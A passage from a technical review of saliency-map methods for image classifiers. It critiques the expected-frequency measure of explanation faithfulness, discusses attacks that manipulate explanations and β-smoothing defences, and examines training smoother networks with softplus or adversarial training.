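where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω. EF is therefore an average frequency in which each frequency counts in proportion to its power. Suppose a map has power shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at frequencies of 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles. Its EF is

0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.0.

A smoother map with shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has an EF of 0.4. With the mean left out, row A of the pixel scores in the first section has an EF of 1.3, and row B, which has the same edge plus a flicker, has an EF of 1.8.

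A real saliency map has two dimensions, so Mehrpanah and colleagues average the power over all directions at each frequency. There are about ten times as many waves with 50 cycles as with 5, so summing the power instead would give more weight to higher frequencies.

The researchers also replace each value in the map with its rank before applying the Fourier transform. The row 0.001, 0.003, 0.002, 0.004, 5, 8, 6, 9 becomes 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 7, 6, 8. Ranking makes EF independent of the overall size of the gradients, which helps when methods produce values in different units. But in this row, a difference of 0.001 between neighboring values in the background counts as much as a difference of 2 on the object. The researchers acknowledge that ranks are sensitive to small variations in the gradient, and they average over 1,000 images to reduce this problem.

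### The explanation gap

The explanation gap compares the network f with the surrogate f̃ that a method explains in its place:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

where the integral runs over the training data. The raw gradient has a gap of zero because it has no surrogate other than the network itself. The gap grows with the number of pixels and depends on the data, so gaps from different datasets are not comparable without some normalisation.

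Guided Backpropagation gives a simple example of an implicit surrogate. In the two-pixel network from the first section, S = 3h₁ − 2h₂, the derivative reaching h₂ is −2. Guided Backpropagation blocks negative derivatives at ReLUs, so its map is (3, 3) wherever h₁ is active and (0, 0) elsewhere. This is the gradient of 3h₁, the network without its second unit. At the input (0.60, 0.59), the raw gradient is (1, 5), and its squared difference from the map is 2² + 2² = 8. At (0.60, 0.61), h₂ is inactive and the difference is zero.

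Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the gap is hard to measure directly because most surrogates are implicit and inaccessible, so they look for a proxy. But the formula needs only the surrogate's gradient, which is the saliency map. For SmoothGrad, one can add up the squared differences between the smoothed map and the raw gradient. Units are a bigger obstacle, because Grad-CAM's values are activations multiplied by gradients, and subtracting the raw gradient from them would mostly measure the difference in scale. Ranking the pixels would deal with this too, without a Fourier transform.

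### From the gap to the proxy

The derivation of the proxy starts with Parseval's theorem, which states that a function has the same total squared size whether one adds it up over inputs or over frequencies. Since differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency,

G(f, f̃) ∝ ∫ ω² |F(ω) − F̃(ω)|² dω,

where F and F̃ are the Fourier transforms of the network and the surrogate. Here ω is a function frequency, not a spatial one.

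The two ways of computing the mean squared gap agree for the function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x). With noise of σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad's surrogate is x + 0.0135 sin(20x), so the sine terms differ in amplitude by 0.0865. Multiplying this by the frequency, 20, gives 1.73. Half the square of 1.73 is 1.5, which matches the value in the section on SmoothGrad.

The theorem requires an integral over all possible inputs, while the gap covers only the data. For the unit max(0, x) with noise of σ = 0.1, the squared difference between the raw and smoothed slopes integrates to about 0.023 over all x, all of it near the kink at x = 0. If every data point lies above x = 1, the gap over the data is practically zero, but the frequency version still includes the difference near the kink.

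The next step drops the low frequencies. In earlier work on spectral properties, Mehrpanah and colleagues described many explanation methods as low-pass filters, which leave low frequencies almost unchanged. The network and the surrogate should therefore agree at low frequencies, so only high frequencies should contribute to the gap.

For SmoothGrad, the assumption is reasonable but not always safe. With σ = 0.1, the blur removes 86 per cent of a wave with k = 20 and 12 per cent of a wave with k = 5. The slow wave with k = 5 would contribute as much to the gap as the ripple with k = 20 if its amplitude were about 29 times as large. A difference that large is possible, because networks tend to learn slow variation first.

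For other methods, there may be no reason to expect the low frequencies to agree. In the two-pixel network, Guided Backpropagation removes the unit h₂, including its slow trend. On their conference poster, Mehrpanah and colleagues write the surrogate as the network convolved with a smoothing function. That formula is exact for SmoothGrad, but no such convolution turns 3h₁ − 2h₂ into 3h₁.

Even the high-frequency part of the integral is out of reach, since nobody can compute the Fourier transform of a network with 150,528 inputs. The spatial spectrum of a saliency map, by contrast, is easy to compute. The researchers therefore replace the gap with

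ΔEF = |EF(∇f) − EF(e)|,

where e is the method's map. This replacement moves from function frequency to spatial frequency, and it depends on a theorem that connects the two.

### The spectral-tail theorem

According to the theorem, if neighbouring pixels in the data are strongly correlated, a trained network whose power spectrum has a heavier tail also has a gradient map whose spatial spectrum has a heavier tail. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove it with kernel methods, which write a function as

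f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with one term for each training image xᵢ. The kernel k measures how similar two images are, and the weights αᵢ come from training. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this, with a particular kernel called the neural tangent kernel. For ReLU networks, it closely resembles the Laplace kernel exp(−r), where r is the distance between the images. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at r = 0, and so its spectrum has a heavy tail. The Gaussian kernel exp(−r²) has a rounded peak and a light tail.

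The proof uses a single training image and compares its brightness with that of the image being explained along a row of pixels. If the image being explained is darker on the left and brighter on the right, the two brightness curves cross. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, the difference between the curves is roughly a straight line near the crossing. The kernel's input therefore changes at a roughly steady rate along the row, so the kernel's slope appears as a pattern across the pixels. A sharp peak in the kernel produces a sudden jump in the map, which has a heavy tail in spatial frequency, while a rounded peak produces a gradual change.

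By this derivation, the map's spectrum near the crossing is ω² times the kernel's. A kernel with a heavier tail therefore still produces a map with a heavier tail, but the two tails are not "directly proportional", contrary to the theorem's wording.

A more serious problem is that the proof applies the kernel to each pixel separately, although the Laplace and Gaussian kernels compare whole images. With the total distance r = ‖x − x₁‖, the gradient of exp(−r) is

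−exp(−r) (x − x₁)/r.

This is the difference between the two images multiplied by a single number. For the Gaussian kernel the gradient is −2 exp(−r²)(x − x₁), the same difference image with another multiplier. Suppose that four neighbouring pixels differ by −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The four calculations give these maps:

| Kernel | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, each pixel separately | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.82 |
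| Gaussian, each pixel separately | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| Laplace, whole image | 0.46 | 0.23 | −0.23 | −0.46 |
| Gaussian, whole image | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.36 |

The jump in the middle appears only in the first row. When the kernels compare whole images, both maps have values in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1 : −2, so their power shares and EF are identical. With many training images, the map is a weighted sum of such difference images, and the choice of kernel changes the weights. A sharper kernel may therefore still lead to grainier maps, but the proof does not show this. The proof would work for a kernel based on the sum of absolute differences between pixels, since its slope jumps at every crossing, but the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network does not have that form.

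Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that assuming correlated pixels also has limitations. The assumption rules out sharp edges in the images, and no one has proved that the features a network learns inherit the correlation of its data. Yet the spectra they measured jump at the highest frequencies, which they attribute to the network's reliance on the edges of objects. Strides and pooling could also cause such jumps, as Muzellec and colleagues found in other networks.

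The experiments support the conclusion better than the proof does. Among networks that differed only in how rounded their activation functions were, those with sharper kinks had heavier spatial tails. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation also generally made the tail much heavier, while skip connections made it only slightly heavier. Changing the depth from four to seven layers had little effect.

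In the theory of Balduzzi and colleagues, skip connections preserve correlations between gradients. This might suggest a lighter tail instead, although the theory does not cover variation between the pixels of a trained network's map.

### Equal scaling is not a bound

The last step in the derivation relates the size of the gap to the size of ΔEF. Mehrpanah and colleagues insert the spectrum of a Laplace kernel, 2b/(1 + b²ω²), where b sets the kernel's width, into the formulas for EF and the gap, and integrate over a limited range of frequencies. Both integrals shrink in proportion to 1/b when b is very large and in proportion to b when b is very small. The table gives their values for frequencies from 1 to 10.

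| Width b | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF integral, ∫ ω · 2b/(1 + b²ω²) dω | 0.99 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 0.46 |
| Gap integral, ∫ ω² · 2b/(1 + b²ω²) dω | 6.6 | 43 | 17 | 1.8 |
| Ratio | 6.7 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The two integrals rise and fall together, and their ratio stays within a factor of two, but this doesn't guarantee that a small ΔEF means a small gap. Each integral describes one kernel, whereas the gap and ΔEF both compare two functions. Two functions can have the same spectrum and still have very different gradients.

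No constant C makes the bound G ≤ C · ΔEF hold for every pair of maps. For example, a linear classifier of four pixels with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) has a gradient map with the same values. All the map's power is at two cycles, so its EF is 2. Shifting the map by one pixel, with the edge wrapping around, gives (−1, 1, −1, 1). Every entry now has the wrong sign, and the squared differences add up to 16, but the EF is still 2. ΔEF is therefore 0, which makes the right-hand side of the bound 0 for any C.

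The shifted map even has a surrogate, the linear function −S, whose score rises exactly when the original classifier's score falls. A blank map would have a gap of only 4.

A small squared difference between two maps does not guarantee a small ΔEF either. With the mean left out, the map (1.01, 1.01, 0.99, 0.99) has an EF of 1 and (1.01, 0.99, 1.01, 0.99) has an EF of 2. Their squared differences add up to only 0.0008, but ΔEF is 1, half the highest frequency that four pixels can represent. EF depends on each frequency's share of the power, not the amount of power, so faint variation on a nearly flat map has the same EF as strong variation with the same pattern.

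### The results for seven methods

Mehrpanah and colleagues computed EF and ΔEF for seven methods. Besides those already discussed, they included DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference image, and LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. They tested a small convolutional ReLU network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, as well as two pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They multiplied all values by a constant, so only comparisons between values are meaningful.

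| Method | Small ReLU network: EF | ΔEF | ResNet-50: EF | ΔEF | ViT-B/16: EF | ΔEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.263 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.017 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.253 | 0.010 | 0.221 | 0.001 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.294 | 0.031 | 0.222 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.254 | 0.009 | 0.224 | 0.003 |
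| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.133 | 0.130 | 0.181 | 0.041 |
| LRP | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.282 | 0.019 | – | – |

On the small network, SmoothGrad had the largest ΔEF, just ahead of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. All three lowered the EF by about a quarter. Grad-CAM had by far the largest ΔEF on both ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-50 it halved the EF, but SmoothGrad lowered it by only 6 per cent.

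SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differ by 0.007 on the small network, and both values come from one trained network. The researchers report very small standard deviations over the 1,000 images, but these don't measure variation between training runs. In a separate experiment with ten runs per setting, EF varied between runs, which the researchers attribute to the random initial weights. The two methods may therefore rank differently on another network of the same kind.

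Guided Backpropagation lowered the EF on the small network but raised it on ResNet-50. LRP also raised it on ResNet-50. These increases don't fit the account of explanation methods as low-pass filters. Because ΔEF is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a method made the map smoother or grainier.

Grad-CAM's EF on ResNet-50 is half of the raw gradient's, which seems surprisingly high for a map with a 7 by 7 grid. The raw gradient may have had most of its power at fairly low frequencies, or enlarging the grid may have added high frequencies. If the software repeats each value as a square block instead of blending neighbouring values, the edges of the blocks contribute to the EF although they have nothing to do with the network.

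### ReLU and GELU in a vision transformer

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two versions of ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, to see whether GELU's smoothness explained the model's low values. Some of their printed ΔEF values do not match the EFs beside them. The table compares each printed ΔEF with the difference between the method's EF and the raw gradient's.

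| Method | ReLU: EF | ΔEF, printed | ΔEF, from the EFs | GELU: EF | ΔEF, printed | ΔEF, from the EFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.239 | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.239 | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.244 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.253 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.253 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.247 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.245 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.254 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
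| Grad-CAM | 0.205 | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.197 | 0.033 | 0.051 |

Differences of 0.001 are probably due to rounding. The larger mismatches, for Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, disappear if the ReLU and GELU columns for ΔEF are swapped.

The swap probably affected the ΔEFs, not the EFs. Guided Backpropagation changes the derivative only at ReLUs, so in a network without them it should return the raw gradient. Its EF is almost the same as the raw gradient's in the column labelled GELU (0.247 and 0.248) but differs in the ReLU column, as expected if the EFs are in the right place. This matters because the raw gradient's EF is slightly lower with ReLU than with GELU, the opposite of what the researchers' theory predicts, and swapped EFs would have removed this contradiction.

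The contradiction with the theory therefore remains. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers may correspond to a different kind of kernel from the Laplace kernel, and conclude that the transformer architecture affects EF more than the activation function does. The difference between 0.239 and 0.248 again comes from one network of each kind, so it could also be due to chance.

### A trade-off by definition

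On the small network, SmoothGrad's EF and ΔEF add up to 0.286 + 0.104 = 0.390, and Grad-CAM's add up to 0.293 + 0.097 = 0.390. Both sums equal the raw gradient's EF. This is no coincidence. Whenever a map has a lower EF than the raw gradient,

ΔEF = EF(∇f) − EF(e),

so the sum is the same for every method. In a plot of ΔEF against EF, all the smoothing methods for one network lie on a single straight line, and no method could possibly lie below it.

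The tables therefore can't be evidence that smoothing reduces faithfulness, because ΔEF counts each reduction in complexity as an equal loss of faithfulness. If SmoothGrad lowered the EF in the MNIST experiment of Yeh and colleagues, ΔEF would record a loss of faithfulness even though infidelity improved greatly. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe EF and ΔEF as two orthogonal axes, but for a fixed network, a smoothing method can move along only one line.

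ΔEF can still rank methods by how much they change the average frequency, but the ranking doesn't match other evidence about faithfulness. Guided Backpropagation has a lower ΔEF than Grad-CAM on all three networks in the main table, although its maps barely change when the higher layers lose their learned weights. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the worst ΔEF, even though average pooling makes its unclipped cell values add up exactly to the class score minus a constant. ΔEF penalises the enlarged map for being coarse, whether or not it highlights the right cells, though the exact sum doesn't make that map accurate at the level of pixels.

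### What one number leaves out

The power spectrum of a map discards the phases, which record where each wave peaks, and EF reduces the spectrum to one number. Two maps can therefore have the same EF even if their phases or power spectra differ.

Two maps with the same expected frequency (EF) may show the same pattern in different places. If a map of one of Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST images highlights only the digit, a wrap-around shift can move the highlight to the uninformative half without changing the map's EF. Deletion and infidelity tests would detect the error.

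Maps with different spectra can have the same EF. The map with power shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has an EF of 1.0, and so does a map with all its power at one cycle. A method that turned the first map into the second would remove everything at two and three cycles and still have a ΔEF of zero. The small ΔEF values for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in the tables therefore don't mean that their maps resemble the raw gradient. Integrated Gradients weights derivatives by changes in the pixels, so its map can differ greatly from the raw gradient pixel by pixel, but its ΔEF on ViT-B/16 was only 0.001.

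Comparing the whole spectra instead of their averages would detect the second kind of error but not the first. Comparing the maps directly would detect both.

### Maps without a surrogate

The explanation gap assumes that the map is the gradient of some function. Averages of squared gradients can fail the test for this from the section on SmoothGrad, and so can Integrated Gradients. For S = x₁x₂ and a black baseline, its map is

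(x₁x₂/2, x₁x₂/2).

The derivative of the first component with respect to x₂ is x₁/2, and that of the second with respect to x₁ is x₂/2. These differ unless the two pixels are equally bright, so no smooth function has this map as its gradient. Integrated Gradients therefore has no surrogate here, and the gap is undefined. ΔEF can still be computed, but it can't be a proxy for the gap in this case.

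A simple repair is to put the map itself into the formula:

G(f, e) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − e(x)‖² dx.

This definition works for any map with the same units as the gradient, and it agrees with the original one when a surrogate exists. But it drops the idea that the method explains a second, smoother function. The Parseval step also fails without a surrogate, because there is no spectrum to subtract from the network's.

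### The case for ignoring position

Mehrpanah and colleagues present the loss of positional information as an advantage. The power spectrum stays the same when a map shifts, and averaging over directions removes most of the effect of rotation. They acknowledge that ΔEF still resembles a direct difference between the maps' pixels and may correlate strongly with it.

It is sensible to allow for small shifts, since strides, padding and resizing can move a map by a pixel or two, which a viewer would hardly notice. In a direct comparison, such a shift produces a very large error if the map is grainy. In the example with weights (1, −1, 1, −1), the error for the shifted map is four times that for a blank one. The power spectrum, however, is unchanged even by a shift of a hundred pixels, and the purpose of a saliency map is to show where the important pixels are. One could instead shift the map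 by up to two or three pixels in each direction, subtract the raw gradient each time, and keep the smallest difference. This would allow for slight misalignment but still penalize a highlight on the wrong object.

A second argument for ΔEF is that, unlike deletion and insertion scores, it needs no replacement value or order of removal. It also takes little compute, since it requires only the two maps. EF and ΔEF have the same units, so both can appear in one plot. Researchers still have to make choices, such as whether to rank the values and how to average over directions, but they can fix these once for all methods.

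Their third argument is that ΔEF is mainly meaningful for comparing methods. They describe it informally as the amount of engineering that goes into making an explanation simpler. Some of the objections matter less on this reading. None of the methods in the tables deliberately shifts its maps by half an image, and a map with a large ΔEF must differ from the raw gradient, which makes a large ΔEF a useful warning sign for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. A small ΔEF is much less informative, because it can result from a faithful map or from a wrong map with the right texture.

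Mehrpanah and colleagues also stress that reporting a gap does not mean endorsing methods that suppress high frequencies implicitly. They regard their theory as a foundation that still needs a separate version for each image resolution and a more advanced mathematical account of deep networks. In a companion workshop paper, *Toward a Principled Theory of XAI via Spectral Analysis*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour discuss the choice behind the measure, between simplifying the explanation afterwards and designing a network whose explanations are simple from the start. They argue that both strategies rely heavily on heuristics.

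## Training a smoother network instead of smoothing its explanation

Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, can make a saliency map smoother. If researchers swap softplus into a trained ReLU network only to compute the map, the map describes a different network from the one that makes the predictions. Training with softplus from the start avoids this mismatch, but the network that makes the predictions is then no longer a ReLU network.

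### Manipulated maps

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) replaced ReLU with softplus after training to defend against an attack they had designed. The attack changes a photograph almost imperceptibly and leaves the classifier's output nearly the same, but turns the saliency map into one the attacker chose. In one example, the attack gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. In another, it made the map display a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

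The attack uses gradient descent to find an image x′ that minimizes

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the saliency map, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second keeps the output where it was. Gradient descent on the first term needs the network's second derivatives, which are zero inside every linear region of a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore searched with a softplus copy of the network, then tested the resulting image on the original.

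The attack was tested on six explanation methods for VGG-16, including the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, with 100 ImageNet images per method. The manipulated maps closely matched their target maps. Every image kept its predicted label, and the network's output typically changed by only about 0.001. The attack worked about equally well on three other architectures.

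The two-pixel network from the first section shows why this is possible. At the input (0.60, 0.59), its score is 0.55 and its gradient is (1, 5). At (0.59, 0.5933), about 0.01 away, the score is still 0.55, but the gradient is (3, 3). Both gradients are exact, so a manipulated map can be faithful to infinitesimal changes in the input, but it does little to explain why the network recognised a dog.

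### Curvature

Inputs with the same score form a surface, or a line if there are only two pixels. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction changes along the surface only where the surface bends. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. In the two-pixel example, the line turns by 34 degrees at a single point, where its curvature is infinite.

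Softplus spreads each turn over a distance. Its slope rises from 0 to 1 over a width of about 1/β, and its second derivative is never larger than β/4. For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q),

where p and q are nearby inputs with the same score, n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, and d is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. λ_max is the strongest curvature in the area, and C depends on the network's weights.

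The proof first shows that the network's second derivatives are at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. Dividing this limit by the gradient's length gives a limit on the curvature, so the theorem also requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length. Adding up the curvature along the path then gives the bound. If the two-pixel network uses softplus with β = 12.3, its gradient directions at the two inputs above differ by only 1.4 degrees.

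For a deep network, the bound may be too loose to be useful because C contains products of the weight sizes of all the layers. Two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the bound adds no information once βC · d exceeds 2. A smaller β tightens the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove that every network's map becomes more stable.

### Softplus at explanation time

The defence, called β-smoothing, replaces every ReLU with softplus when computing the map and leaves the deployed network unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well. As they lowered β, the maps of manipulated images came to resemble the original maps. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect, but SmoothGrad needs a separate run for each noisy copy, while β-smoothing needs only one. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also much less successful than attacks on the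 unsmoothed ones.

For a single unit max(0, w·x), they proved a direct link between the two methods:

E[∇g(x − ε)] = ∇g_{β/‖w‖}(x).

The left-hand side is SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies, and the right-hand side is the gradient of the unit with softplus in place of the ReLU. The noise ε has a logistic distribution, close to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.74/β. The smoothed slope of a ReLU is the probability that the noisy unit is active. For logistic noise, this probability is a sigmoid, which is the slope of softplus.

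(The proof gives each pixel independent logistic noise, then treats the combined noise in the direction of w as logistic too. That is exact only if w involves a single pixel, so in general the equation is an approximation.)

The two methods agree closely on the two-pixel network. At (0.60, 0.59), SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives (1.67, 3.79), and β-smoothing with β = 12.3 gives (1.67, 3.80). The match depends on both hidden units having weight vectors of the same length, because otherwise a single β corresponds to a different noise level for each unit. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues claim only that the maps look similar.

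β-smoothing therefore explains another surrogate, which has the original network's weights but a different activation function. This surrogate is explicit, so anyone can check how well it classifies. The check matters because β = 1 can be a lot of rounding. In the two-pixel network, it changes the score at (0.60, 0.59) from 0.55 to 0.98 and the gradient from (1, 5) to (0.64, 2.65).

Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that raw gradient maps become more like those of Guided Backpropagation and LRP as β falls. This resemblance is a reason to run the parameter-randomisation test on β-smoothing, though it doesn't prove that β-smoothing is as insensitive to scrambled weights as Guided Backpropagation.

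### Softplus in training

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) moved the smoothing into training. It combined softplus with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and with a penalty on the Hessian, the matrix of the network's second derivatives. A bound for a single unit f(x) = H(w·x) shows why all three should help:

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

This version of the bound comes from Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. For a ReLU, the bound is infinite because of the kink. For softplus, max|H″| is β/4, so a small β lowers the first factor. Weight decay lowers the second, and the Hessian penalty acts on their product. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* found in its experiments that each measure made the maps more stable to random noise added to the images. *Provable Robust Saliency-based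 Explanations* (2022) later used the same measures as baselines and noted that computing the exact Hessian penalty is very slow.

These papers aimed at robustness, while Mehrpanah and colleagues trained with softplus to get maps that are smooth across pixels. For their small convolutional network on Imagenette, the expected frequency (EF) of the raw gradient map fell from 0.390 with ReLU to 0.202 with softplus at β = 0.9. SmoothGrad maps of the ReLU network had an EF of 0.286.

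Training with softplus lowered the EF without changing the explanation gap, which is zero for the raw gradient of every network.

Smoothing methods also had less to remove on the softplus network. SmoothGrad's ΔEF fell from 0.104 on the ReLU network to 0.005 on the softplus network, and Grad-CAM's fell from 0.097 to 0.025. Guided Backpropagation's fell from 0.090 to zero, but only because the method acts on ReLUs and the softplus network has none.

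Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated the comparison for β values up to 10, with ten random starts per dataset. They used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette at two image sizes. In all four settings, EF increased with β on average. Individual networks varied, which the researchers attribute to the random initial weights.

### The smoothing lemma

A lemma in the same paper explains why training with a rounded ReLU should give a function with fewer high frequencies. It concerns the neural tangent kernel, which the spectral-tail theorem also uses. For one hidden layer, the kernel is built from averages of the form

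E[φ(z₁)φ(z₂)],

where φ is the activation function or its slope, and z₁ and z₂ are the sums that a unit with random weights computes for two images. Both sums are Gaussian with variance σ², and their correlation c is higher the more similar the images are.

If φ is the slope of a ReLU, the average is the probability that the unit is active for both images. This equals 1/2 − |θ|/2π, where θ is the angle between the images and c = cos θ. The probability has a kink at θ = 0, where the images point in the same direction. This kink gives the kernel a sharp peak, and therefore a heavy tail.

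Blurring φ with a Gaussian is equivalent to adding independent Gaussian noise to z₁ and z₂. The noise increases the variance of each sum but leaves their covariance, cσ², unchanged, so their correlation falls. Even for two identical images, the correlation stays below 1, where the kernel's kink would be.

The lemma defines β as the precision of the Gaussian, which is one divided by its variance, so the noise should raise the variance of each sum from σ² to σ² + 1/β. The printed proof mistakenly gives σ² + β at this step. The table shows the resulting correlation for two identical images when σ² = 1.

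| Precision β | Correlation with σ² + 1/β | Correlation with σ² + β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With 1/β in the formula, the kernel becomes sharper as β grows and is sharpest for the ReLU, which is the limit of infinite β. This agrees with the paper's experiments. The printed formula contradicts them, because it makes the kernel smoother as β grows and smoothest for the ReLU.

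The width of softplus's bend is proportional to 1/β, so the matching precision grows as β². The paper describes precision and β as proportional, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the direction of the result.

The lemma is about function frequency, so it implies less grain in the map only when combined with the spectral-tail theorem, whose proof has a gap. The measured EF values are therefore better evidence that training with softplus makes the maps smoother.

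### Accuracy and early stopping

Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network once it reached a fixed validation accuracy of 60 per cent on Imagenette, 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 or 80 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Because ReLU networks learn faster, they did this to compare networks that perform equally well. These limits are well below the 96, 91 and 90 per cent that Bhusal and colleagues reached on the same datasets with ordinary training and other architectures. The EF results therefore describe networks too inaccurate for practical use.

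Early stopping could also affect the comparison. A ReLU network that reaches the limit quickly has less time to move away from its random initial weights. Balduzzi and colleagues found that deep ReLU networks have very disordered gradients before training, so some of the extra grain may be left over from the start. But stopping early can also reduce grain, because networks tend to learn slow variation before fast variation.

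To check, Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limit and trained for about 200 epochs, until the learning curves levelled off. Networks with a higher β still had heavier spatial tails, but the trend was less clear than before.

Without the limit, networks with a lower β also had lower validation accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues expected this because they think a smoother network can't learn as much high-frequency information. If they are right, some of what smoothing removes is information the ReLU network was using. The comparison of ReLU6 and GELU in *GmNet* supports the same conclusion. But Mehrpanah and colleagues also note that researchers have spent many years refining how to choose initial weights for ReLU networks, and have done less of this for smoother ones. Part of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from poorer training, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

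### Other design choices

Softplus at β = 1 gave a lower EF than ReLU in plain networks and in networks with batch normalisation, skip connections or both. Changing the learning rate altered the shape of the spectrum but not the general behaviour of its tail. The trend also held for networks trained on Imagenette images of four sizes, from 46 to 224 pixels across.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images had a negligible effect on the spectrum, unlike the noise SmoothGrad adds when computing an explanation. Training on noisy images evidently did not produce a smoothed version of the network.

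Replacing the activation function is probably only a partial remedy for a standard classifier such as ResNet-50, because the network would still contain batch normalisation, which makes the spatial tail heavier.

### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues kept the usual architectures but used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered to raise its loss as much as possible, within a limit on how much each pixel can change. They set the limit to 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to one brightness level on Imagenette. Tan and Tian's result that robust networks have robust explanations suggests that adversarial training should stabilise the maps.

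The researchers combined it with a smoothing block placed after the network's first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a 3 by 3 filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result back to the original maps. The block stays in the network during and after training, so the raw gradient still explains the deployed network.

The experiments used a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette. The table gives results for raw gradients, averaged over 1,000 images that all three versions of a network classified correctly. The Gini index is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the saliency. ROAD is the test by Rong and colleagues that hides the shape of the removed area, and higher scores are better.

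| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
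| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training concentrated the saliency on fewer pixels, especially on the two datasets of small images. It also reduced how much the maps changed when noise was added to the image, and the smoothing block reduced this change further. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on the small images and more than 25 on Imagenette.

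Relative output stability (ROS), for which lower is better, got worse. It is the largest value, over nearby images x′ with the same predicted label, of

‖(M(x) − M(x′)) / M(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖,

where M is the map, z contains the class scores, and the division by M(x) is pixel by pixel. Bhusal and colleagues interpret a high ROS as a sign that the map fluctuates even when the output hardly changes.

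The formula for ROS may explain why it got worse even though the maps became more stable under noise. ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's scores. Suppose a small change to the image moves an ordinary network's map by 10 per cent and its scores by 0.05, which gives a ratio of 2. If the same change moves an adversarially trained network's map by 6 per cent and its scores by 0.02, the ratio is 3, although both the map and the scores are more stable. Adversarial training is designed to keep the output steady, so it tends to shrink the denominator. A sparser map also has more values near zero, and dividing by them to get the relative change inflates the numerator.

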